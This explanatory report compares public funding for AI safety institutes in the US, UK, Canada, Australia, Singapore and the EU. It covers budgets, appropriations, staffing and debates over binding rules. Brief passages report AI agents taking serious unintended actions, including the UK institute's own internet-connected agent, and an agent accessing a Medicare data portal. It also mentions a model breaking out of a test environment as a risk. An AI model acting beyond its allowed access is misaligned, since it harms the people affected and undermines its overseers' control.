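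*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches much higher figures with a model of a benevolent planner who decides on society's behalf. The planner would give up 70 per cent or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This assumes the value of extra consumption falls only moderately fast as people get richer. If it falls faster, the planner would either not build the technology or give up almost everything to avoid the risk.

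Both calculations show what people should pay if they accept the stated risks and value their lives consistently, but voters may do neither. Many have no settled estimate of the risk, and someone who would pay a lot to avoid extinction might still doubt that a testing institute can prevent it.

The Program for Public Consultation's February 2026 survey gives a better idea of how the public might respond to a price. Its proposal for an AI agency, which 80 per cent of respondents supported, had no price attached, but several other proposals included costs. Seventy-five per cent supported spending $13 billion more on addiction treatment, and 79 per cent supported $25 billion for preschools. Seventy-five per cent also supported paid family and medical leave, even with a new payroll tax of 0.2 per cent on both workers and employers.

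These results suggest that stating a price would not have reduced support for the AI agency much, and that people take little notice of the amount. In a second survey in March, 74 per cent supported spending up to $40 billion on housing for low-income people, and the same share supported $25 billion for a similar programme that included middle-income households. The addiction proposal alone would cost 1,300 times the US center's $10 million. In February, the median respondent said 10 per cent of the federal budget should go to foreign aid, many times the share the United States has usually spent.

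A poll that asked only whether the center should have $20 million instead of $10 million would therefore probably find a comfortable majority in favour, but it would reveal very little. To be more informative, it would have to give respondents the current figure and make them choose where the extra money would come from, such as the rest of NIST's budget. Even a plain question about whether to raise, keep or cut the center's funding would improve on existing polling. The Program for Public Consultation asked such a question about the military, after telling people that its budget was about $1 trillion. It found that 44 per cent wanted to increase the budget, 34 per cent to keep it the same and 23 per cent to reduce it.

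## How much money has the United States given its institute?

Congress gave the center about $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, so a poll that told people the center's current budget would have to use roughly that figure. The Trump administration has asked for $27 million for 2027, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not decided.

The center's money is part of NIST's AI budget, which is part of NIST's total budget. Both of these larger budgets have changed for reasons that have little to do with the center, so they are easy to misread. Between 2025 and 2026, NIST's total rose by 60 per cent while funding for its own research programmes fell.

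### FY2024: the first $10 million

No president asked Congress for the institute's first money. The request for fiscal year 2024 went to Congress in March 2023, eight months before the government announced the institute. Congress finished that year's spending law in March 2024, when the fiscal year was almost half over, and the institute got $10 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received the same amount in 2025 and 2026. (CAISI is the name that the center took in 2025.)

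NIST as a whole received $1,460.0 million for 2024, according to slides that Gates and Szakal presented in March 2026. About $303 million of that was for earmarks, which are outside projects that members of Congress choose. NIST's research programmes, which include the institute, received $857.2 million.

### FY2025: a larger request that lapsed

In March 2024 the Biden administration asked for an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing at NIST, according to a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025). The request covered NIST's AI work in general, so the whole sum can't be counted as a proposed raise for the institute. It would have nearly doubled NIST's entire AI appropriation for 2025, which the agency later put at $51.0 million.

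Congress never held a separate vote on that increase. It passed a full-year continuing act, which extends the previous year's funding, instead of an ordinary spending bill for the Commerce Department. The act became law on 15 March 2025, almost two months into Donald Trump's second term, and kept the 2024 arrangements in place until the end of September. The institute kept its $10 million and NIST's research programmes kept their $857.2 million. NIST's total fell to $1,157.0 million, but only because the act included no earmarks for it.

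A continuing act holds most programmes at their previous funding level whether or not lawmakers like them, so the outcome is weak evidence of what Congress thought about the institute.

NIST also didn't use all the AI money it had that year. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows $51.0 million appropriated for AI in 2025 but only $38.2 million in obligations, which are commitments to pay for things such as salaries and contracts. For 2026, NIST expected to commit $70.0 million against $56.0 million in new appropriations. The extra $14.0 million, presumably left over from earlier years, is more than the center's whole annual budget.

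NIST's accounts don't divide the unused money between the center and the rest of the agency's AI work. If much of it belonged to the center, then the pace of NIST's hiring and contracting limited the center in 2025 more than its funding from Congress did. The AI program's staffing is consistent with this, since it had 81 positions but the equivalent of only 67 full-time employees. However, the program is several times larger than the center, so neither the unused money nor the staffing figures show how much the center spent.

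### FY2026: proposed cuts that Congress mostly refused

In its first full budget, the new administration proposed cutting NIST's budget to $831.9 million, about $628 million less than in 2024. Nearly half of the reduction would have come from removing earmarks. Ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise small manufacturers, would have saved another $175 million, and research cuts would have saved $150 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* lists no increases for any program. The proposal would have removed 556 positions from the laboratories.

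The administration may not have wanted to cut the center. NIST presented the reductions as a way to concentrate on priorities such as AI and quantum science, and the work it planned to reduce or end included environmental measurement, atomic spectroscopy and firearm forensics. The center might have kept its funding within a much smaller agency, but the request offered it no growth.

Congress rejected most of the plan. The House passed the final bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ, and the White House supported it. In its summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee described the bill as a rejection of the $150 million research cut.

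That description is right about the proposal but makes the result sound better than it was. Congress made a small cut instead of a large one, reducing research funding apart from earmarks from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. NIST's total rose by $690.2 million to a record $1,847.1 million in 2026, but $663.2 million of the rise was earmarks, and most of the remainder was for repairs and maintenance. The record total therefore indicates almost nothing about money for testing AI.

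### The center did not receive $55 million

The 2026 law set a minimum of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work and a maximum of $10 million for the center. A common mistake is to give the larger figure as the center's budget. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article from Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, puts $55 million in a headline about AI safety but later lists only $10 million for the center's operations.

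The center's $10 million in the explanatory statement must be part of the $55 million, because NIST's accounts show $56.0 million for all of its AI work in 2026, including the center. Adding the two sums would wrongly suggest that NIST had $65 million for AI.

The other $45 million or so pays for AI work elsewhere in NIST. Some of that work is relevant to safety, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations identify and manage the risks of the AI they use. The $55 million is a reasonable figure for US spending on AI standards and measurement in general, but using it for the body that tests frontier models makes that body look more than five times as well funded as it is.

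### Why some official papers give $11.0 million

NIST counts the center's existing budget as $11 million, even though the explanatory statement allowed "up to" $10 million. Neither its 2027 submission nor its budget slides explain the discrepancy, but the two sets of figures for 2026 differ in a way that may explain it.

| Fiscal year 2026 | Explanatory statement | NIST's figures |
|---|---|---|
| All AI work at NIST | At least $55 million | $56.0 million |
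| The center | Up to $10 million | $11 million |
| AI work outside the center | About $45 million | About $45 million |

NIST's total for AI is $1 million above the minimum Congress set, and its figure for the center is $1 million above the maximum. The amount for everything else is the same in both columns. The simplest explanation is that NIST put an extra $1 million into AI and counts it in the center's budget.

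That might not break the instruction. Congress allowed up to $10 million "to expand on" NIST's AI efforts through the center, and NIST may read this as a limit on the expansion rather than on the center's total cost. In that case, $1 million of existing staff or equipment could fall outside the limit.

Inflation could also explain the extra $1 million, but only if NIST assigned the center the whole adjustment for rising costs in its AI budget. NIST added $0.947 million for those costs when it prepared the 2027 request, and $10 million plus that amount rounds to $11 million. But NIST raised its AI, quantum and biotechnology budgets by the same 1.7 per cent, and at that rate the center's share of the adjustment would be less than $0.2 million.

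The center's budget has been nearly flat for three years, whether the figure is $10 million or $11 million.

### FY2027: a raise for the center and cuts for the rest of NIST

The administration's 2027 budget request, sent to Congress in April 2026, is the first from either president to specify a large increase for the center. NIST asked for an additional $16.053 million, which would bring the center's budget to about $27 million.

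Gates and Szakal's June slides give $28.0 million instead. The difference seems to be the same inflation adjustment. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, splits the $17.0 million rise in NIST's AI budget into $0.947 million of adjustments to existing costs and $16.053 million to expand the center. Adding only the expansion to $11 million gives $27 million, while adding the full $17.0 million gives $28.0 million. The $27 million figure is better because it is the total in the formal request and leaves out inflation costs that belong partly to other AI work.

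About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of frontier models, including work on "frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The request also mentions chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and the study of Chinese models. The center would remain a testing body, but some of the new money would go to work that most people wouldn't call safety.

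NIST planned to fill 34 new positions, including AI researchers, evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cybersecurity. All but three of the jobs would pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. NIST assumed that hiring would take time, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time employees in the first year. Pay and benefits would account for $5.1 million of the increase, or about a third. Another $3.0 million would go to research contracts and $1.8 million to equipment, with most of the rest going to other outside services and running costs.

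In return, NIST promised to publish more test reports on frontier models. With the increase, it expected to publish eight in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029, compared with four in 2027 and five a year by 2029 without it. The number of reports is a narrow measure, because a report can cover one model briefly or several in depth, and some of the center's most useful work may never be public. But it does give a rough idea of what the administration thought $10 million or so a year could buy.

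The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. Removing earmarks accounts for two-thirds of the cut. Excluding earmarks, NIST would lose about $330 million, or 28 per cent. The administration again proposed ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. It also proposed cutting quantum research by $28.0 million, biotechnology by $19.4 million, and basic measurement science by more than either.

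The center's expansion was the only programme increase in the request. Its share of NIST's AI budget would grow from about a fifth to more than a third, while the rest of the AI budget would barely change. The administration wanted a much smaller NIST but was prepared to more than double the center's budget, so it is hard to attribute the center's small budget in 2027 simply to White House hostility. But a bigger center would still depend on NIST for buildings, computing systems and administrative staff, so cuts elsewhere in the agency could offset some of its gains.

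### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

Twenty-six outside organisations also asked Congress to increase the 2026 funding for both NIST and the center, in a letter to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee on 21 April 2026. They did not propose an amount. The signatories were advocacy groups, companies and universities, including Carnegie Mellon, the University of California, Berkeley, and the software company Workday. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), gave separate 2026 figures of $55 million for NIST's AI work and $10 million for the center.

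The letter cannot have had much effect on the first House draft, because the copy published by the House Appropriations Committee (2026) is timestamped 24 April, three days after the letter.

The House version would give NIST $1,299.8 million, far more than the president requested. The extra money would go to the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which the House kept at $175 million, and to $274.6 million in earmarks. The House proposed $725.4 million for NIST's own research programmes, slightly less than the president's $729.2 million. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the reduction from the previous year at $119 million. Giving the center its full raise under the House version would require slightly deeper cuts to other NIST research than the administration had planned.

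In their June slides, Gates and Szakal break down the House version of the bill by account and programme but give no figure for the center. That figure would normally appear only in the text accompanying the bill.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was slower, releasing five spending bills on 12 November. The draft that covers NIST had "June 2026" on its title page, with a blank space for the day, so the committee had apparently meant to finish months earlier. The committee labeled the text a draft for its own use in preparing for a markup, the meeting where members amend and vote on a bill.

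The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a short summary of the draft, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. It mentions AI as one of four fields related to funding for NIST and the National Science Foundation, but gives no amount for the center. It also doesn't separate earmarks from NIST's other money, so it's unclear whether the Senate would fund NIST's research programmes more generously than the House. Both chambers, however, want to give NIST more than the president requested.

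Any amount for the center in a House or Senate document is only a proposal until the two chambers agree on a final law and joint statement. The government is currently running on a continuing resolution, a temporary version of the act that funded it in 2025. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* says the resolution expires on 11 December 2026 and funding levels are still unsettled. Agencies under such a measure normally spend at the previous year's rate, which for the center is roughly $10 million a year. If Congress passes another full-year continuing act, the request for $27 million could lapse, as the Biden administration's request did in 2025.

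### The effort to write a budget into law

A separate group of lawmakers has been trying to make the center permanent in law and raise its spending level. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total.

Obernolte considered his own bill's figure "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, arguing that the center would have too many responsibilities for the lower amount, but then withdrew the amendment. According to Roll Call, he acknowledged that no one could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, for much the same reason.

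The amendment failed even though the committee's senior members from both parties were sympathetic to it. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress, and promised to work on the number later. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, would have voted for the $100 million. The committee never voted on the amendment, so there is no record of how many other members would have supported it.

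Obernolte was more definite a month later, at a hearing on 22 July, when he put the center's real needs at "closer to $100 million a year". He cited OpenAI's disclosure the day before about the attack on Hugging Face. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", but FedScoop does not report him endorsing a figure.

The $100 million looks like an informed guess, since Obernolte did not publicly break it down into staff, computing and other costs. It would be nearly twice what NIST had for all its AI work in 2026. With 34 new positions planned, the center could not spend that much quickly without large contracts for computing or outside testing, and the bill's hiring limit would have made it even harder.

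The $20 million the bill would authorize is twice the existing $10 million, but less than the $27 million the administration had already requested for 2027, the bill's first year. The lower figure would not necessarily limit the center's budget, because Congress can appropriate more or less than a law authorizes. The bill's main value to the center would therefore be legal permanence.

Obernolte could also get the center authorized through a broader draft bill that he is leading with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would also include safety provisions for frontier models and limits on state AI laws. Including the center in a larger bill could help its authorization pass, or could tie an uncontroversial measure to a much more disputed one.

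### The figures by fiscal year

The last column leaves out earmarks where the sources separate them, because they account for most of the large swings in NIST's total.

| Fiscal year | What the president requested | What Congress provided for the center | What the center could spend | NIST's budget without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing for the institute, which did not exist yet | $10 million | $10 million | $1,157.0 million |
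| 2025 | $47.7 million more for all AI work at NIST | $10 million, under a full-year continuing act | $10 million | $1,157.0 million |
| 2026 | No increases at NIST, and a total of $831.9 million for the agency | Up to $10 million, within at least $55 million for AI at NIST | $10 million, or $11 million by NIST's count | $1,183.9 million |
| 2027 | $27 million for the center ($28.0 million in NIST's slides), and $853.9 million for NIST | Undecided in early December 2026 | Roughly the 2026 rate, under a continuing resolution until 11 December | House version: $1,025.2 million. Senate draft: $1.1 billion, possibly including earmarks |

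## How much money has the United Kingdom given its institute?

The UK institute has a planned budget of £60 million for 2026–27, about eight times what Congress gives the US center. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. Like the US center, the institute still can't make a company submit a model for testing, and the Labour government has not passed the binding rules for leading AI developers that it promised in 2024.

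### The first £100 million

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million, the figure often cited for Britain, for the taskforce that became the institute. Viscount Camrose, then a technology minister, called it "start-up funding" in a written answer to Parliament that September. No official document seems to include the number of years the money covered or the amount the taskforce and the institute spent from it.

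Spending the whole £100 million between April 2023 and March 2025 would average £50 million a year. That is plausible because it is a little below the budgets that followed, but it is only a guess. DSIT has since planned about three times as much for the five years from April 2025 alone, so the £100 million can't be all of the institute's funding until 2030, although the Centre for Future Generations' table presents it that way.

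### The yearly budgets

The clearest official figures come from DSIT (2025), which published a table of its research and development plans in October of that year.

| Financial year | Official figure for the institute | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | No yearly figure apparent, only the £100 million in start-up funding | Camrose's written answer, September 2023 |
| 2024–25 | No yearly figure apparent | None |
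| 2025–26 | £66 million | DSIT's research plans, October 2025 |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | DSIT's research plans |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | DSIT's research plans |
| Years not stated | An additional £120 million | HM Treasury, October 2026 |

The last four years in DSIT's plans total £240 million, a figure that news reports often give without saying that it covers four years. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the figure comes from the government's 2025 spending review, where it was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to expand the development and use of AI in Britain.

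Under those plans, the institute's funding would fall by 9 per cent in 2026–27 and then stay at £60 million until 2029–30. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, that sum will buy in 2029–30 what about £57 million bought in 2026–27. DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation over the same period. Of the nine organisations and programmes in its table, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU programmes would receive less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. According to a footnote, the institute's money was to "maintain current operations".

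The Sunak government promised to hold the institute's funding at its 2024–25 level. There is no official figure for that year, so nobody outside government can tell whether £60 million a year meets that promise.

It is also hard to check what the institute actually spends. DSIT warned that its plans were a guide and might not match final spending. Its annual report (DSIT, 2026) divides £15.5 billion of spending in 2025–26 among more than a dozen bodies and budget areas, but has no separate entry for the institute, which was then a directorate within DSIT. The £66 million for that year is a planned budget, so the institute may have spent more or less.

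### The extra £120 million

By October 2026 the government wanted the institute to do more than maintain its operations. HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million for testing new AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards. If the money covers the same four years as the 2025 settlement, the total will rise from £240 million to £360 million, an average of £90 million a year. If it runs from April 2027 until 2030, the yearly budget will rise to £100 million.

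Under the heading "AI Security", the Treasury listed four investments worth £415 million in total. Of this, £120 million is for the institute, £165 million is for protection against biological threats, and £130 million is for two cyber-defence projects.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million. At that exchange rate, the existing £60 million a year is about $80 million, eight times the American $10 million. This is probably how the Associated Press calculated its eight-to-one ratio. The ratio will rise when the extra money arrives, unless Congress approves the $27 million that the Trump administration has requested for 2027.

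After Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, his government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which is "an eternity in AI". A minister assured the Lords that the main public research funder would keep its £9.22 billion, but Computer Weekly does not report a similar assurance about the institute's £60 million. The Treasury's announcement of extra money suggests that the institute has at least not lost its funding in the move.

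### Staff, computing and grants

DSIT's plans give a single figure for the institute and do not divide it between staff, computing and grants. DSIT reported that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff, so the £66 million budget for 2025–26 works out at up to £660,000 for each of them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute pays less than private companies do, so technical salaries are unlikely to account for most of the budget. The rest presumably covers computing, outside contracts, grants and other employees.

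Computing may be a growing part of the institute's costs. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do in a cyberattack, because a model may do better when testers pay for more computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A budget frozen at £60 million would have forced the institute to test fewer models or test them less thoroughly.

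The institute's budget may not include all of its computing. The government has separately committed £1 billion to expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for British researchers, and any time the institute gets on them would be a further subsidy.

The grant programmes are easier to identify, and they are small. The government announced £8.5 million for research on systemic safety, which concerns how AI affects the systems and institutions that society relies on. Feryal Clark, then a minister at DSIT, told Parliament in an October 2024 written answer that projects could receive up to £200,000 each. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reports that a later £5 million Challenge Fund offered grants of the same size. The fund supports work on problems including misuse and human oversight of AI systems. Even if the institute had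 paid out the whole Challenge Fund in 2025–26, it would have used less than 8 per cent of that year's budget.

### What the money has bought

By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 AI models, according to a written answer by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. DSIT repeated that figure in its annual report the following July, so the total is probably higher by now. In another answer, in March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the tests had found many vulnerabilities. Ministers and developers have an interest in describing this work as a success, and outsiders can't judge most of it because the institute often tests models privately before release.

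Its published work is easier to assess. The Frontier AI Trends Report, released in 2025–26, compiled results from the institute's tests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. The report also found that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026, the institute published results showing a faster pace, with the length doubling every five months since late 2024.

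The institute has also built Inspect, free software for testing AI models. Several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States, so Britain is paying for part of other countries' testing.

Testing powerful AI has its own risks. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister told Parliament that the institute was responsible for one of several incidents that summer in which AI agents took serious actions their operators had not intended. The institute had deliberately given its agent internet access. After detecting the problem, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings. It is now adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, both of which will presumably make its tests more expensive.

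### Why the institute has no legal powers

The institute was set up to give the government and companies better information, while any rules would come from elsewhere. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator" and will not be responsible for decisions to release a model. It was also not supposed to declare a model safe.

For a while, rules seemed likely. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI. In an October 2024 written answer, Clark repeated that promise and said the government intended to put the institute "on a statutory footing". Ministers also accepted a parliamentary committee's view that Britain needed an AI-specific law, and said they would soon consult the public on one, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science,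 Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

A statutory footing would make the institute harder for a later government to abolish, as the American bills would do for the US center, but it would not by itself give the institute statutory powers. SCL reports that the aim was to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. The binding rules were a separate part of the plan, so the institute might still have relied on developers' voluntary cooperation for its testing even if Labour had passed the law it promised.

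The commitment then weakened. In January 2025 the government still planned "new, binding requirements" on leading developers, according to an answer published by UK Parliament (2025). By the end of March, a few weeks after ministers changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security", Clark referred in another written answer to an "ambition" to legislate. In July an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Late that year, ministers set aside the idea of a general AI bill.

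Britain shows that a government can fund testing well without passing the rules voters say they want. About eight in ten people in the UK support mandatory safety testing, but the tests they pay for still require the companies' consent.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The government mainly argues that AI has too many uses for one set of rules. A hospital, a bank and a police force can use the same model in very different ways, and each already has a regulator that understands its risks. Narayan used this reasoning in an April 2026 written answer about requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He said the institute's role is to build the evidence government needs to make decisions.

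This is a good argument against a single law for all AI, but it doesn't rebut the case for the narrower law that Labour promised. That law would have applied to a few developers, and some of the risks it was meant to address arise before anyone uses the product. For example, no hospital or bank regulator oversees a model that breaks out of a test environment. Clark and Narayan both referred to "most" or "the vast majority" of AI systems, which leaves room for treating the most powerful ones differently.

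The government can also argue that voluntary testing works, because the institute's access to models has improved without a law. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Two years later DSIT reported agreements with all the major frontier developers, and a minister told the Lords in a June 2026 debate that the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release.

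In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, which showed how easily it could lose access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days, but argue that the institute can no longer take it for granted. A larger budget would not have helped. A British law requiring access might not have solved the problem either, because American companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. But it would have given Britain something besides goodwill to bargain with.

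Other critics object that testing without enforcement leaves the public unprotected. In a 2026 Commons exchange, a minister defended combining existing regulation, new powers over illegal chatbot content and voluntary testing. Labour MP Anneliese Dodds replied that the institute's testing had not stopped Grok, an AI chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. The example is a little unfair to the institute, which concentrates on security risks, but it illustrates that finding a problem does not mean being able to stop it.

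The Ada Lovelace Institute has made the argument from public opinion most directly. A speaker in a June 2026 debate quoted it as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### Renewed pressure for a law

The summer's incidents raised the question of legislation again. In September 2026, a committee chair asked in a House of Commons letter whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient. In a statement to Parliament that month, Narayan offered the institute no new powers. The institute would supply evidence while ministers considered changes to cybersecurity standards and guidance.

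By October Narayan sounded more open to a law. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also warned that Britain can't isolate itself from models that developers abroad release openly, and said AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Ministers had not agreed on how far any rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

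*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's work but identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. These include the lack of a legal right to examine models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt a model's deployment. The £120 million announced three weeks earlier fills none of these three gaps, because each would need a change in the law.

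## How much have other governments spent?

Canada and Australia have published the clearest budgets for AI safety institutes outside the United States and Britain. In 2024 Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and in June 2026 it announced another C$50 million. Australia is giving its institute A$29.8 million over four years. The sums usually quoted for Singapore and the European Union are older and funded bodies that also do other work.

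### Canada

The Canadian institute is an office in the federal industry department that relies on other organisations for its research. *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) describes two streams of work. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation in Toronto, funds projects led by outside researchers. The National Research Council, a government body, carries out projects that the government chooses, such as work on cybersecurity.

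More than half of the original C$50 million goes to CIFAR. The industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists a C$27 million agreement with CIFAR, running from November 2024 to March 2029, in its public record of grants. That leaves C$23 million, or about C$4.6 million a year, for the National Research Council's projects, the office and everything else.

CIFAR has been slow to award its share. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reports that it gave C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, compared with about C$6 million a year at an even pace. New grant programmes often start slowly, and some of the C$27 million presumably covers administration, so the low figure doesn't prove that the institute has more money than it can use.

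The CIFAR projects cover a wider range of problems than the British and American institutes do, including disinformation campaigns, companion chatbots, AI-generated evidence in court and models that handle some dialects badly. One project, by the Vector Institute in Toronto, assessed the reliability of 11 leading models, which is closer to what other institutes call testing. Canada is therefore funding work on some of the everyday harms that people may have in mind when they ask for AI rules, but this leaves less of its small budget for testing frontier models.

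Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, counts 13 government projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and autonomous AI agents. The institute has also signed an agreement to work with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, on safety research and testing.

The second C$50 million came with a national AI strategy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched on 4 June. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the money will "expand the capabilities" of the institute to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models. That wording suggests new money rather than a repeat announcement of the first C$50 million, but the commitment has no stated period. If spent over five years, it would double the institute's average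 budget to C$20 million a year.

The same strategy included C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses, according to McLauchlan (2026), *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. The government sees the two aims as compatible. It wants 60 per cent of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent, and regards public distrust as one of the main obstacles.

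That distrust shows in the figures the government quotes in the strategy, where 34 per cent of Canadians consider AI good for society, 36 per cent consider it harmful, and half regard it as a threat to humanity. This unease resembles that in Britain and the United States, but the figures don't measure how many Canadians want rules or compulsory tests. The government plans new privacy and online-safety laws and a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products. It has promised to work with the companies on frontier models.

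### Australia

The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* lists A$3.6 million for 2025–26, A$10.5 million for 2026–27, A$7.8 million for 2027–28 and A$8.0 million for 2028–29. The official total is A$29.8 million, but ministers and journalists often give A$29.9 million, the sum of the four rounded figures.

From 2029–30 the institute is due to receive A$7.9 million a year with no end date. A later government could still cut that, but the institute won't have to win a new grant after its first four years, as Canada's might. However, the plan allows for no growth. Funding peaks in the second year, probably because of the cost of computer systems, and then drops by about a quarter.

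*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released through a freedom-of-information request, describes the institute as a branch of the department with four teams. One tracks new risks and harms, one tests advanced models, one advises government agencies and one handles relations with regulators. Testing therefore presumably gets only part of an already small budget. The institute "has no statutory powers" and doesn't enforce anything.

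Ministers preferred this arrangement to new rules. At a press conference in November 2025, assistant minister Andrew Charlton argued that any rules made then would "unquestionably be out of date in six months or twelve months' time" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). This is a good reason to have staff who keep up with the technology, but a weaker reason to have no rules, since a regulator with the right powers could update its rules.

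The Australian government, like Britain's, once seemed to be heading towards binding rules. Dudley-Nicholson writes in *AI on a budget* that the institute replaced an advisory body announced in 2024 that was expected to develop mandatory guardrails. At a Senate hearing, independent senator David Pocock called the government "really out of step with most Australians" on AI and asked why the institute had so much less money than its British and Canadian counterparts. Industry minister Tim Ayres replied that the investment was substantial and that the institute would get stronger over time. Pocock may be right about public opinion, but Dudley-Nicholson doesn't mention a poll when describing the hearing.

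In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026), a member of the Australian parliament, proposes A$100 million a year for Australia's institute, more than 12 times its planned long-term budget. Chaney presents this as a chance to lead a growing industry and manage risks, and points out that the federal budget is A$735 billion.

The government has since moved back towards regulation. iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office* reports plans for an office to coordinate AI regulation. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports a further proposal for a regulator, made after an AI agent accessed a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A regulator would need money for investigations and enforcement, so its budget could not simply be added to the institute's and compared with what other countries spend on testing.

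### Singapore and the European Union

The usual estimate for Singapore is about 10 million Singapore dollars (S$10 million) a year, which the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, gives as A$11 million. This figure may be an average taken from a larger grant rather than a yearly budget. The Centre for Future Generations traces Singapore's funding to a S$50 million grant in 2022 for the Digital Trust Centre, which later became the country's institute. Dividing that grant by five years gives S$10 million a year.

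If that is where the estimate comes from, Singapore chose the amount more than a year before the Bletchley summit, for a centre that was not yet serving as an AI safety institute. The sum would be very weak evidence of how Singapore responded to later worries about frontier AI. The funding would also run out in about 2027 unless the government renewed it. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations said it was unknown how much was left.

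Singapore's institute, which answers to the Infocomm Media Development Authority, works on testing, safer model design and ways to show where AI-generated content comes from. Starting from an existing centre seems to have helped, because the institute had already tested a frontier model for weaknesses by 2024. It and Britain also lead joint tests of how models behave in different languages. Canada has contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

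The Centre for Future Generations reported €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office in 2024. This money came from existing budgets, so creating the office did not increase EU spending by that amount. Because no period was stated, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, assumed in its comparison *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) that the money covered five years, or €9.3 million a year. If it covered two years, the office had about €23 million a year.

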